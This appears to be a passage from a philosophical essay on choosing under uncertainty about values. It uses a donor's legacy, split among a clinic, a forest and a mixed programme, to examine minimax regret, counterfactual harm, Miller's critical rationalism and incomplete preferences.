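The donor could toss a coin between the clinic and the forest. She would then have an even chance of a regret of 0 or 10 on each hypothesis, so her largest expected regret would be 5, which is lower than the mixed programme's. This is an improvement only if she measures regret before the toss. Once the coin has landed, she will fund either the clinic or the forest, each of which has a largest regret of 10. If she is worried about ending up far from the best option, the coin doesn't help. Dividing the money equally between the two would help, provided that half the money does half as much good. It would guarantee the coin toss's average scores, which dominate the mixed programme's.

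The rule also depends on the common scale. If we multiply the nature scores by ten, the largest regrets become 100 for the clinic, 70 for the mixed programme and 10 for the forest, so the rule selects the forest. Normalising the scores would remove this effect, but it has the same drawbacks here as in averaging.

### Does "avoidable" make the menu relevant?

The donor violates independence of irrelevant alternatives when she switches from the clinic to the mixed programme. This condition requires that a new option not change what she chooses unless she chooses the new option. No single ranking could produce both of her choices, because it would have to place the clinic both above and below the mixed programme. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) has a similar example, in which a player called Ida is indifferent between three actions until one becomes unavailable, and then strictly prefers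 one of the remaining two. To describe someone like Ida, we have to list what she would choose from each set of options.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that firms competing for a contract may be able to exploit this when planners use minimax regret, as they often do for infrastructure and flood defences. In the legacy case, the managers of the mixed programme could take the money away from the clinic by persuading a landowner to offer the forest.

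A defender of the rule can reply that the word "avoidable" implies dependence on the menu. While the forest is not for sale, the donor can secure at most 5 points for nature, and funding the clinic secures 3 fewer than that. Once the forest is for sale, funding the clinic secures 10 fewer points for nature than the most she could secure. The clinic hasn't changed, but funding it now involves more avoidable harm.

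This seems to explain why the *size* of an option's regret depends on the menu, but it doesn't explain why the *ranking* should. Expected regret also depends on the menu, yet adding the forest raises it by 2.8 for both gifts, from 1.2 to 4.0 for the clinic and from 3.0 to 5.8 for the mixed programme, so the clinic still has the lower expected regret. The forest also adds 7 points to each gift's regret on the nature hypothesis. This raises the clinic's largest regret by 7, but the mixed programme's by only 2, from 5 on welfare to 7 on nature. The ranking reverses under minimax regret because that rule depends only on each option's largest regret. A donor can care a great deal about avoidable harm and still see no reason to ignore the smaller regrets.

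### The axioms

One possible reason is that minimax regret follows from general conditions on choice that seem plausible in themselves. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares several rules for choice under uncertainty in this way ("nature" is whatever determines the unknown state of the world), and he published a set of axioms in 1954. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) uses a modified version of those axioms. Applied to gifts and value hypotheses, the conditions are as follows.

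| Condition | What it requires | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | For a fixed set of gifts, the donor can rank them all, without circles | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the gifts or the hypotheses changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | A gift that scores higher on every hypothesis ranks higher | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Arbitrarily small changes in the scores do not reverse a strict preference | Yes | Yes |
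| Column duplication | Listing the same hypothesis twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | An even mix of two equally ranked gifts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Mixing every gift with the same fixed prize does not change their order | Only if the prize scores the same on every hypothesis | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a gift never changes the order of the others | Yes | No |
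| Independence of never-uniquely-best alternatives | Adding a gift does not change the order of the others if, on each hypothesis, some existing gift is at least as good | Yes | Yes |

Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules that meet the first six conditions, only maximin also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and the restricted form of independence. Only minimax regret also satisfies full independence and the condition in the last row. So a donor who accepts the first six conditions has to decide whether to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives or full independence.

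Uncertainty about values gives the donor a good reason to keep full independence. Suppose we add 100 to every nature score. The worst scores are then 10 for the clinic, 5 for the mixed programme and 0 for the forest, so maximin switches from the mixed programme to the clinic. The regrets stay the same, because the best score on the nature hypothesis rises by the same amount. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this property bonus invariance and list maximin among the rules that lack it. The zero point of a value hypothesis is usually a convention, so a rule that doesn't depend on it has an advantage. To use minimax regret, the donor has to compare the size of a point on the two hypotheses, but she doesn't have to compare individual scores across them.

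The condition in the last row also partly protects against manipulation. Adding the dreadful clinic, which upset the normalised averages, does not raise the best score on either hypothesis, so no other gift's regret changes. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this condition makes minimax regret incompatible with the decoy effect, in which people come to favour an option after someone adds an inferior version of it. The forest, by contrast, can change the donor's choice because it is the best gift on the nature hypothesis.

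Symmetry is harder to accept. It requires that relabelling the hypotheses change nothing, so the donor must treat welfare and nature alike, although she has a credence of 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. Column duplication also rules out equal credences, because listing welfare twice would double its share. These conditions suit someone who has no idea which hypothesis is right, but the donor has an opinion, and the theorem gives her little reason to discard it.

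Symmetry also requires some overlap between the scores in different columns. Puppe and Schlag show that if every possible payoff in some states is lower than every possible payoff in the others, the axioms no longer single out one rule. The axioms then allow an agent to ignore the bad states, or the good ones. This applies to minimax regret as well as maximin, even though regret depends only on differences within a column. If no possible outcome for nature is comparable with any possible outcome for human welfare, the axioms do not favour minimax regret.

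Later authors used different axioms. According to Anderson and Zachary's summary, Takashi Hayashi (2008) gave conditions that only regret-based rules can satisfy, and Jörg Stoye gave eight that together imply minimax regret. Two of these eight replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. One is close to the condition in the last row of the table. The other applies when no existing option's outcome depends on the scenario. In that case, adding an option must not change the choice unless the agent selects the new option. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) also interprets violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as revealing ambiguity, meaning that the agent can't settle on a single probability. On this interpretation, the donor's switch shows that she lacks firm credences, but it doesn't follow that someone who lacks firm credences ought to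 switch.

### Manski's defence

The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret as a practical rule for public decisions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers a planner whose evidence is consistent with several theories. Scientists often respond by picking one theory, for example the simplest, and planning as if it were true. Manski sees no good reason to think this leads to better decisions. The planner can instead keep all the credible theories and choose a policy that works reasonably well whichever is true.

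He illustrates the rule with a choice between two treatments whose effects are known only within bounds. Suppose close monitoring would keep between 50% and 60% of patients healthy, and aggressive treatment between 30% and 90%. Maximin favours monitoring, because its worst outcome is 50% rather than 30%. But monitoring could be as much as 40 points worse than aggressive treatment (50 against 90), whereas aggressive treatment could be at most 30 points worse than monitoring (30 against 60). Minimax regret therefore favours aggressive treatment.

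If the planner can give different patients different treatments, Manski's formula assigns aggressive treatment to a share equal to

largest regret of monitoring ÷ (largest regret of monitoring + largest regret of aggressive treatment)

In this example the share is 40 ÷ 70, or about 57%, and the largest regret falls to about 17 points. Maximin would still give everyone monitoring. Manski argues that dividing the patients limits the damage from either mistake. For the legacy, the formula divides the money equally between the clinic and the forest.

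Manski also argues that regret measures the harm from errors better than conventional hypothesis tests do. Medical researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. They have no principled reason for this asymmetry, and the test does not measure how much patients lose from each mistake. With two treatments, the regret of a decision rule is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the loss from doing so. If the treatments differ by 20 points and a rule chooses the worse one 10% of the time, its regret is 2 points, whichever treatment is better.

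Anderson and Zachary, who are more critical of minimax regret, agree that it can be better than minimising the worst cost. If one scenario is a disaster whatever the planner does, a planner who minimises the worst cost will base the whole decision on tiny differences within that scenario, which minimax regret avoids. Anderson and Zachary also drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to 0.329. Choosing the decision with the lowest average cost each time gives 0.325, the lowest achievable figure. Minimax regret is therefore close to the best possible result in this setting, although the comparison is based on averages, which require probabilities that the planner supposedly doesn't have.

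This argument supports the rule well when the planner is uncertain about facts, but less clearly when the uncertainty is about values. In Manski's framework, society supplies a welfare function, and researchers supply the list of possible states. The welfare function puts lives saved and side effects on one scale, so the planner can compare regret across states. The donor is uncertain about the welfare function itself, so she has to find a common scale before she can use the rule.

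Manski says that when no policy dominates, a planner can call her choice reasonable by some criterion but can't call it optimal. He does not claim that minimax regret proves a policy best. The planner could claim optimality by accepting one theory and rejecting the rest, but that claim would be fragile.

### Confidence and evidence

Minimax regret, like maximin, ignores the donor's credences, so an extreme hypothesis has even more influence than under averaging. Suppose the earlier hypothesis, which puts the forest 1,000 points above the clinic, also puts it 500 points above the mixed programme. If her credence in that hypothesis is 0.0001, it shifts the comparison between forest and clinic by only 0.1 points under averaging, and the clinic still wins, but under minimax regret the forest wins as long as the hypothesis is on her list. Anderson and Zachary make a related complaint that, in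 planning, the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Halpern and Leung describe a compromise, called minimax expected regret, for agents whose credences are imprecise. The agent finds each option's highest expected regret over a set of credences and chooses the option for which this is lowest. The rule gives the same choice as averaging when the set contains a single credence, and the same choice as minimax regret when it contains every possible credence. If the donor can say only that welfare is at least as likely as nature, the highest expected regrets are 5 for the clinic, 6 for the mixed programme and 10 for the forest, so she should fund the clinic. If her credence in welfare could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, the figures are 7, 6.4 and 8, so she should fund the mixed programme, even though averaging would not favour it at any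 single credence in that range.

Using sets of credences can make it difficult to learn from evidence. In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs, breaking either one cake or ten. The client will accept one broken cake but not ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for a new batch is worth 0 in both cases, and opening the box to count is worth 5,001 or −4,999. Counting has a maximum regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each alternative. Suppose a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. This makes one broken cake more likely, but a robot that only lists the two hypotheses can't use this evidence, because both are still possible.

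Halpern and Leung propose weighting each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, and multiplying the regrets by these weights. After the report, the weight of the ten-cake hypothesis falls to about 0.39 of the other's. The largest weighted regret of continuing is then about 3,900, which is lower than 4,999, so the robot should continue. The donor could weight her hypotheses similarly, and would fund the clinic once nature had less than half the weight of welfare. But it is hard to say how likely a philosophical argument for nature would have been if only welfare mattered, so this method seems harder to apply to values than to the cupcake case.

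Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, identify another problem with evidence. Someone who uses minimax regret to plan a response to each piece of evidence she might receive may want to abandon the plan when the evidence arrives. Under certain conditions, her plan is the one an agent would make if he held a particular set of credences, called a least favourable prior. To remain content with the plan, she would have to update those credences, which may be nothing like her own.

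The legacy shows how artificial these credences can be. If the donor may use lotteries, minimax regret recommends the coin toss between clinic and forest, which is optimal for someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in welfare. The corresponding credence is 0.375 if the forest is removed, and about 0.91 if the forest stays and the nature scores are multiplied by ten. The credence changes even though the donor has learned nothing about welfare or nature. By contrast, an agent who averages the scores using her own credences, and updates those credences in the standard way, has no reason to abandon her plan.

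### Regret and responsibility

The rule might have a moral basis if regret corresponded to what others could hold the donor responsible for. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, examine this for agents with several values. In their example, a robot called Anna cleans a shopping centre, with tasks such as watering plants, emptying bins and cleaning windows, while a customer called Ben may get in her way. Anna is passively responsible for a failure if, given what Ben did, she could have prevented it by acting differently. Before acting, she can consider the worst set of failures for which each strategy might make her responsible.

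Parker and colleagues prove that a strategy minimises this anticipated responsibility if and only if it minimises the largest regret. They define regret without numbers, as the set of values that the agent satisfied or violated but would not have under an alternative. They argue that this makes explanations easier to understand. For example, Anna can say that both of her strategies might leave the plants dry, but that one would at least get the bins emptied.

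They also consider excuses. Anna has an excuse for not following another strategy if Ben might have done something that would have made her own choice turn out better than that strategy. If others accept such excuses, a strategy minimises her responsibility if and only if no other strategy dominates it. Applied to the legacy, with hypotheses in place of Ben's possible actions, this excuses all three gifts. For example, a donor who funds the clinic can point out that it would have been the best choice if welfare were what mattered. So the link between responsibility and minimax regret holds only if others reject such excuses.

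The theorem does not independently support minimax regret, because its proof works by showing that anticipated passive responsibility and anticipated regret are the same set. Anna also knows her values and how to rank them, so she is uncertain only about Ben. The theorem does show a gap in the rule, though. A mixed programme that scored 4 for welfare and 5 for nature would be worse than the actual one, which scores 5 on both, but minimax regret would permit it because both have a largest regret of 7. The donor should therefore rule out dominated options separately.

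Parker and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, on which an excuse counts only if Anna's strategy might have done better by at least as much as it did worse. They rejected it because it can lead to circular preferences. In their example, the first of three strategies completes 3, 2 or 0 tasks, depending on which of three things Ben does. The second completes 0, 3 or 2, and the third 2, 0 or 3. If we compare them in pairs by their largest shortfall, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. When all three are available, they tie.

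### Harm compared with a default

In everyday speech, harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, not just failing to do the best thing for them. If the donor would otherwise leave the money in a bank, which scores 0 on both hypotheses, none of her gifts does harm in this sense, yet even the mixed programme has a largest regret of 7.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm by how much worse a person's outcome is than it would have been under a default action, such as a placebo or standard care. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% under both, so they have the same expected regret. But 10% of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have recovered untreated,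 and treatment 1 causes no such deaths.

Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%, so both have a net gain of 30%. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and they account for this by subtracting an extra penalty, λ × harm, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm.

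Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but put the harm at 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, when the doctor could have chosen the other one. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of the 20% who die under treatment 1, which gives the 16%. They also object to counting something as a cause of death only if the patient would otherwise have survived. On their view, treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Including the other treatment in the comparison brings their measure of harm closer to regret, though they still measure harm against a default level of utility.

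The size of the penalty for harm is also controversial. *The Application Matters*, a post on a statistics blog in May 2026, describes a choice between two games of Russian roulette, each played with one bullet. The status quo is a six-chamber gun, and the alternative is a seven-chamber gun. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that switching saves a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance that it kills one who would have lived. Suppose a saved life counts as +1 and a death caused by switching as −2. The expected total is then 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so the player should keep the six-chamber gun even though it is more dangerous.

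Koch and co-authors replied that such a preference may be reasonable elsewhere. For example, a physician might stay with standard care to avoid causing deaths, even if this lowers the expected benefit. They added that utility functions are subjective and depend on context. The post accepts that intuitions about roulette may not transfer to medicine, but questions whether "first, do no harm" supports the asymmetry. The Hippocratic Oath does not contain the phrase, but a similar passage elsewhere in the Hippocratic writings tells physicians to help, or at least to do no harm. The post reads this as a commitment to each patient, not as a weighting of outcomes.

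The roulette example also assumes that the games are independent. Suppose instead that everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun. Then switching harms nobody and saves 1 player in 42, so the player should switch. The death rates are the same in both versions, and survival data can't distinguish between them because nobody can observe the same person's fate under both guns. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and their measure requires a causal model as well as outcome statistics.

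The choice of default matters just as much for the donor. Suppose the legacy is the forest itself, and she would have to sell it to pay for either of the other gifts. If keeping the forest is the default, then on the nature hypothesis the clinic does 10 points of harm and the mixed programme 7. With her credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the clinic's expected harm is 4. Subtracting λ times that harm from the clinic's average of 6.8 gives a score below the forest's 4.8 when λ exceeds 0.5. She would then keep the forest, although the scores and credences are the same as when the legacy was money.

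## Can criticism alone decide, without reasons in favour?

A reasonable choice, as defined earlier, is supported by arguments that do not entail it, and an informed critic cannot show it to be mistaken. The philosopher David Miller kept the second condition and rejected the first. He had been a research assistant to Karl Popper, whose critical rationalism holds that we learn by proposing ideas and then looking for what is wrong with them. Parusniková and Taliga (2025) recall in *David Miller (1942–2024)* that several of Popper's other students tried to moderate this philosophy, while Miller made it more radical. If he was right, the woman with the legacy needs no argument for funding the clinic and only has to test it and its rivals against the best criticism she can find.

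### What a valid argument can do

Popper and Miller were deductivists, who thought that reasoning should rely only on valid arguments, in which the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. Suppose the donor argues that she should do the most she can for what ultimately matters, that human welfare is what ultimately matters, and that the clinic does the most for human welfare. It follows that she should fund the clinic, but the argument can't settle her doubts, because she is unsure about its second premise. She could derive that premise from others, but then she would need arguments for those. Miller (2009) makes the general point in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process* that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion.

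Criticism uses the same logic in the opposite direction. If a valid argument leads from a proposal to something false, then the proposal or another premise is wrong. For example, the donor may plan a clinic in a remote valley and then learn that no nurse will work there. She didn't need to justify the plan first to discover this fault. Miller (2007) adds in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* that an argument which assumes its own conclusion achieves nothing, whereas a critical argument can succeed even if it assumes what it refutes.

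The difference is real, but criticism needs premises too, and a premise such as the news about the nurses might be wrong. Miller accepts this. In his lecture slides, *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, he recommends that critics rely on auxiliary assumptions that nobody currently disputes (Miller, 2007). This advice is easier to follow about nurses than about what ultimately matters, where the donor has few undisputed premises.

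On this view, whether a decision is rational depends on how the agent treats the proposal, regardless of where it came from. Miller holds that adopting a policy is "neither dictated by reason nor contrary to it", and that an agent goes against reason only by keeping a policy that has failed serious criticism. If someone asks the donor why she favours the clinic, she can ask in return what is wrong with it.

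### Guessing at the best option

Miller's fullest attack on expected utility is in his 2009 paper, which criticises a book by William Cooper. Cooper argued that logic and decision theory are products of natural selection, which favours organisms that maximise their expected fitness. Miller adapts two of Cooper's diagrams into one showing the choices of a smuggler who is considering replacing his fishing dinghy with a speedboat. Either boat may make the coastguard suspicious, and if it does, the smuggler can bluff or flee. Under expected utility theory, he should choose the combination of boat and response with the highest expected utility, given his estimates of the chances of capture.

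Miller objects that this procedure is mechanical and that the probabilities are suspect. He thinks that in real decisions there are few stable objective probabilities for people's credences to estimate, because the chances depend on everything else that happens, including what people decide. He also denies that the representation theorems show that rational people follow the rule. If the smuggler's preferences meet the axioms, a theorist can describe him as maximising expected utility, but he may be consciously following a quite different strategy.

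Miller advises the agent to try to discover which option has the greatest *actual* utility, and to take it. She can't know that she has chosen well. If she later finds a mistake, she corrects it and guesses again.

Defenders of expected utility also want the best actual result, but they disagree with Miller about what to do when the agent can't tell which option will produce it. His advice, taken literally, can be dangerous in such cases. In Jackson's case, a doctor who has to guess which drug is best must pass over the safe drug A for B or C, although one of those two is fatal and she can't correct that mistake afterwards.

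Miller suggests a better answer in the slides. He says that practical mistakes, unlike mistaken theories, are sometimes irreversible, so we should prefer proposals whose unwanted effects we can undo. He adds that most practical decisions are a matter of satisficing, or finding something good enough. A doctor who follows this advice can prescribe A. But then she is no longer guessing at the option with the greatest actual utility, and Miller does not explain which advice takes priority when the two conflict.

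### Popper's demand and Popper's attitude

Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) proposes what sounds more like a rule for choice, the principle that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He thought that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no comparable appeal to make a contented person happier. He also saw a parallel with science, which in his view advances by eliminating false theories.

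This demand can rank options, and it would rank the clinic first if the clinic prevented more suffering than the other gifts. But it takes a position on what matters, so for the donor it is one more value hypothesis, and she could be as unsure about it as about the other two. Popper did not offer it as a complete ethical theory, and it would make a poor one because, as R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, a ruler with a painless weapon could minimise suffering by killing everyone.

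In the same book, Popper describes rationalism quite differently, as an attitude of reasonableness. He summed it up in the words "I may be wrong, and you may be right", adding that with an effort we may get nearer to the truth. This attitude does not rank options, so the donor and her brother could both have it and still choose different gifts. But each should ask the other for objections and be prepared to give way.

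Miller's rule to drop whatever fails serious criticism is purely negative. How much it helps the donor choose depends on how many of the gifts it eliminates.

### The legacy under criticism

The donor starts with a list of proposed gifts and doesn't have to give reasons in favour of them. She then looks for objections. An objection eliminates a gift if it relies only on premises she accepts. If it relies on one of the value hypotheses, which she takes seriously but doesn't accept, it identifies a drawback but doesn't eliminate the gift.

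| Proposal | Objection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Badly run clinic | The good clinic scores higher for both welfare and nature | Eliminates it |
| Clinic in a remote valley | No nurse will work there | Eliminates this plan, but not a clinic elsewhere |
| Clinic | It scores 2 for nature, and the forest scores 12 | Records a cost |
| Forest | It scores 0 for welfare, and the clinic scores 10 | Records a cost |
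| Mixed programme | Whichever hypothesis is right, another gift would be better | Eliminates it only if she insists on a gift that might be the best |

Criticism rules out neither the clinic nor the forest. Her brother can point out that nature would gain far more from the forest, but this shows that the clinic is a mistake only if nature is what matters. Her higher credence in welfare counts against the forest, but it doesn't show that buying the forest would be wrong.

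The mixed programme fails if she is guessing which option has the greatest actual utility, but it may survive if she wants something good enough. In either case, a new proposal could rule it out. If benefits are proportional to spending, dividing the money equally between the clinic and the forest dominates the mixed programme. So does giving 60% to the clinic and 40% to the forest, which scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 for welfare and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 for nature. Such a division also gives her brother a better way to avoid leaving either value with almost nothing.

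When several proposals survive criticism, the donor may choose any of them, and Miller then advises her to keep looking for faults. Paying the clinic in annual instalments would help, because she could stop if the work went badly. But she would mostly learn about the clinic. If it treated fewer patients than it promised, she would have found an error in the means, but the number of patients treated could not show her that intact nature mattered more. Trial and error works best when the agent would recognise a failure, and someone with uncertain goals may not know what would count as one.

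Reversibility doesn't decide between the options that survive criticism either. If loggers will clear the forest this year, the donor can't later correct the mistake of not buying it. But some patients may die this year without the clinic, and she can't correct that later either.

Criticism may also eliminate every proposal. Suppose the donor refuses any gift that scores less than 6 on either hypothesis. The clinic, the forest and the mixed programme all fail. Miller calls this a state of ignorance, and the only remedy he sees is to produce new proposals and try them. The 60/40 split just meets her standard. If she raised the standard to 7, no division of the money between the clinic and the forest would meet it, because the two scores always add up to 12. She would then have to find another kind of gift or criticise the standard itself.

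### Does choosing among the survivors need induction?

The most familiar objection to leaving open the choice among options that survive criticism comes from science. *Rational Prediction* (Salmon 1981) describes a physicist on a plane who bet a stewardess that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. It did, which refuted the theory that everything loose in the cabin moves backwards. Suppose they want to bet again on another flight tomorrow. Everything they have seen fits both the generalisation that such balloons always move forward and the generalisation that they move forward until today and backwards from tomorrow. Refutation has eliminated neither generalisation, but they support opposite bets.

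Popper advised choosing the theory that has best stood up to severe tests, which he called the best corroborated. Salmon replies that, by Popper's own account, corroboration measures only past performance and doesn't predict the future. He concludes that if we still let it guide our choices, we are relying on induction, the inference from past cases to future ones that Popper rejected, and otherwise we have no rational basis for choosing. John Watkins argued that an agent with two otherwise equal hypotheses should act on the better corroborated one because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon points out that she could also toss a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. Nor does he think it helps to claim, as Popper did, that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. If a sceptic is right that no method of prediction has any rational basis, then nothing is more rational than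 consulting fortune cookies either.

Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, replies that Salmon misunderstands how theories bear on action. In his view, we propose an action and use theories to criticise it, rather than choosing a theory and deriving an action from it. So the more unrefuted laws we have, the fewer actions remain open. For instance, mechanics rules out many bridge designs, but an engineer doesn't deduce a bridge from it.

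This is a good description of design work, but it seems to shift Salmon's problem to the choice of theories more than solve it. A theory can rule out tomorrow's bridge only if it applies tomorrow. Some unrefuted theories imply that steel will lose its strength at midnight, and these would rule out the sound designs. The engineer ignores them, and Salmon can ask why. Miller could reply that the engineer has never adopted such theories, and that she keeps the theories she has adopted until something refutes them. That is consistent, but it makes her starting point a guess.

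The donor's difficulty is slightly different, because she already knows what each gift would achieve. Criticism still leaves her with more than one gift. Since she needs no prediction to compare them, even a complete solution to the problem of induction would not help her choose.

### Known risk and uncertainty

Miller admits that his theory is incomplete here. He gave a lecture on the problem, *Deductivist Decision Making*, in 2008 (listed in the University of Warwick's *Documents from The Legacy of Karl Popper, Oxford, November 2007*). In *Some Hard Questions*, he describes the published version as a hesitant start on what is perhaps the hardest question facing deductivism.

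In the first headache example in Miller's slides, someone can take aspirin, which has survived many tests, or mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tested. Miller calls this a decision under uncertainty. He won't dismiss the macaroons just because they are untested, but he says a decision is more rational the more severely the agent criticises all the alternatives. He suspects biochemistry already rules the macaroons out.

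In the second example, tests have shown that aspirin cures 99% of headaches and macaroons 2%. Miller calls this a decision under risk, and finds it harder. The figures do not rule out that today's headache is among the 2% that macaroons cure. An appeal to the long run may make sense for someone with frequent headaches, but not for someone who will face the choice only once.

Miller tentatively suggests that insurance explains why a prudent traveller assumes the more frequent outcome will happen. If she insures her suitcase against loss, she can plan as if it will arrive, since she will be compensated if it doesn't. She could in principle insure against its safe arrival instead and plan as if it will be lost, but that policy would cost more because suitcases usually arrive. She therefore buys the cheaper one and plans for the suitcase to arrive. Miller has grave doubts about this explanation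 and asks his audience what is wrong with it. One weakness is that insurers set premiums by averaging over many cases, so the traveller relies on their expected values even if she calculates none herself.

The economist Max Albert, another critical rationalist, also distinguishes decisions under uncertainty from decisions under known risk. Known risk usually means that the agent has well-tested probabilities, and uncertainty that she does not. This distinction offers critical rationalists a possible compromise. If a statistical hypothesis has survived severe tests, a critic can use it to criticise someone who picks the macaroons, and the objection to suspect probabilities is much weaker.

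But this compromise would not extend to the donor's credences. Her credence of 0.6 in human welfare isn't a frequency, and no series of trials could test it. She also couldn't insure against being wrong about what matters, because no event would show the insurer that it had to pay.

### Does rational action need good reasons?

Even without probabilities, most people would say that the donor should have some reason for her choice. The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends this view against Miller in *David Miller a racionalita bez „dobrých důvodů“?* (2018). On his account, Miller holds that good reasons do not exist, would be useless if they did, and are unnecessary for rational thought and action. Havlík agrees that our knowledge is always conjectural and that no reason guarantees success, but denies that this rules out good reasons. Someone who compares her options and their likely consequences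 has reasons for her choice, even if it turns out badly.

He also argues that Popper shared his view. Popper wrote that scientists should not drop a well-tested hypothesis without a good reason. He later distinguished positive reasons, which would justify a theory as true, from critical reasons, which can defend a preference for it. The philosopher Alan Musgrave similarly separates reasons for accepting a theory from reasons for thinking it true. Musgrave holds that the best reason for accepting a theory is that it has survived thorough critical discussion.

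Miller allows less than this. If tests refute one theory and not its rival, he concludes only that we should not prefer the refuted theory, not that we should prefer the other. Likewise, his practical advice is only to avoid proposals that have survived criticism less well than others. Havlík tests this advice with a perverse policy of always acting on the *least* tested proposal that nobody has yet refuted. Logic doesn't forbid this, so Havlík thinks Miller can only answer "Why not?" Miller might say that a barely tested proposal has not survived criticism as well as a thoroughly tested one, but he would then be treating survival as a point in a proposal's favour, which is very close to what Havlík and Musgrave mean by a good reason. Havlík finds the same tension in Miller's remark that the hypothesis which has best survived discussion is our best source of true information.

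Miller had already answered a similar charge from Musgrave, who called Miller's version of critical rationalism irrationalism under another name. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller replies that reason can't determine what people should believe, and that those who don't expect it to can use their own judgement and use reason to check it for errors. He adds that Musgrave, by his own admission, can defend his approach only by arguing in a circle. On Miller's account, a choice without supporting reasons is not arbitrary in any damaging sense, because the agent remains answerable to every objection.

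This dispute is partly about words, since the donor can turn almost any reason for the clinic into a criticism of the forest. "The clinic does more for what you think is probably most important" becomes "The forest does nothing for what you think is probably most important." But this only identifies a drawback of the forest, and the clinic has drawbacks too, so she still has to judge which are worse. Miller leaves this to her own judgement and doesn't explain how one such judgement could be better than another if both survive criticism. Havlík's good reasons would let her say more in defence of her choice, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them when they conflict.

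## What may one choose if the conflict between values stays unresolved?

The donor may think for months about giving to the clinic or the forest, listen to her brother's criticisms, and still have no rate at which she would give up points for human welfare to gain points for nature. Some decision theorists think she can choose rationally even so. They use deductive criteria that derive a set of permissible options from her unresolved conflict. If a criterion permits several options, it doesn't select among them.

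### Incomplete preferences

Someone has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. The usual test is whether slightly improving one option would make her prefer it. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of a person choosing between careers in philosophy and law who prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. If she has no settled way of trading off the attractions of the two careers, the extra salary may leave her as torn as before.

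Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give another case. A flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. If you save your father, you will get counselling for your mother's death, and this is slightly better than saving him without it. So if the two rescues had otherwise been equally good, you would now be required to save your father. Bales and colleagues find this implausible, and conclude that the rescues were never equally good.

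Standard decision theory has no advice for such a person, because it compares options by their utilities, and two utilities are either equal or one is larger. Bales and colleagues also argue that nobody could meet the demand for complete preferences, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and people have finite minds. They don't expect this to persuade defenders of the standard theory, who can treat completeness as an ideal.

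Moon (2018) argues in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason* that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell whether an agent's options have no ranking or have one she can't discover. The rules below apply in either case, but the arguments for them are not equally good in both.

### Ranking by unanimity

We can describe the donor's conflict with a set of weights. Let *w* be the weight of human welfare, from 0 to 1, so that nature has a weight of 1 − *w*. The overall scores are then:

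- Clinic: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- Mixed programme: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- Forest: 0w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 12w

| Weight on welfare | Clinic | Mixed programme | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A weight is permissible if the donor has not ruled it out as a way of resolving the conflict. Each permissible weight gives one utility function, and under unanimity ranking she prefers one gift to another if and only if it scores higher on every function in the set. If every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible, the preferred gift must score higher than the other on both value hypotheses, which is slightly more than dominance requires. None of her three gifts scores higher than another on both, so all three remain unranked.

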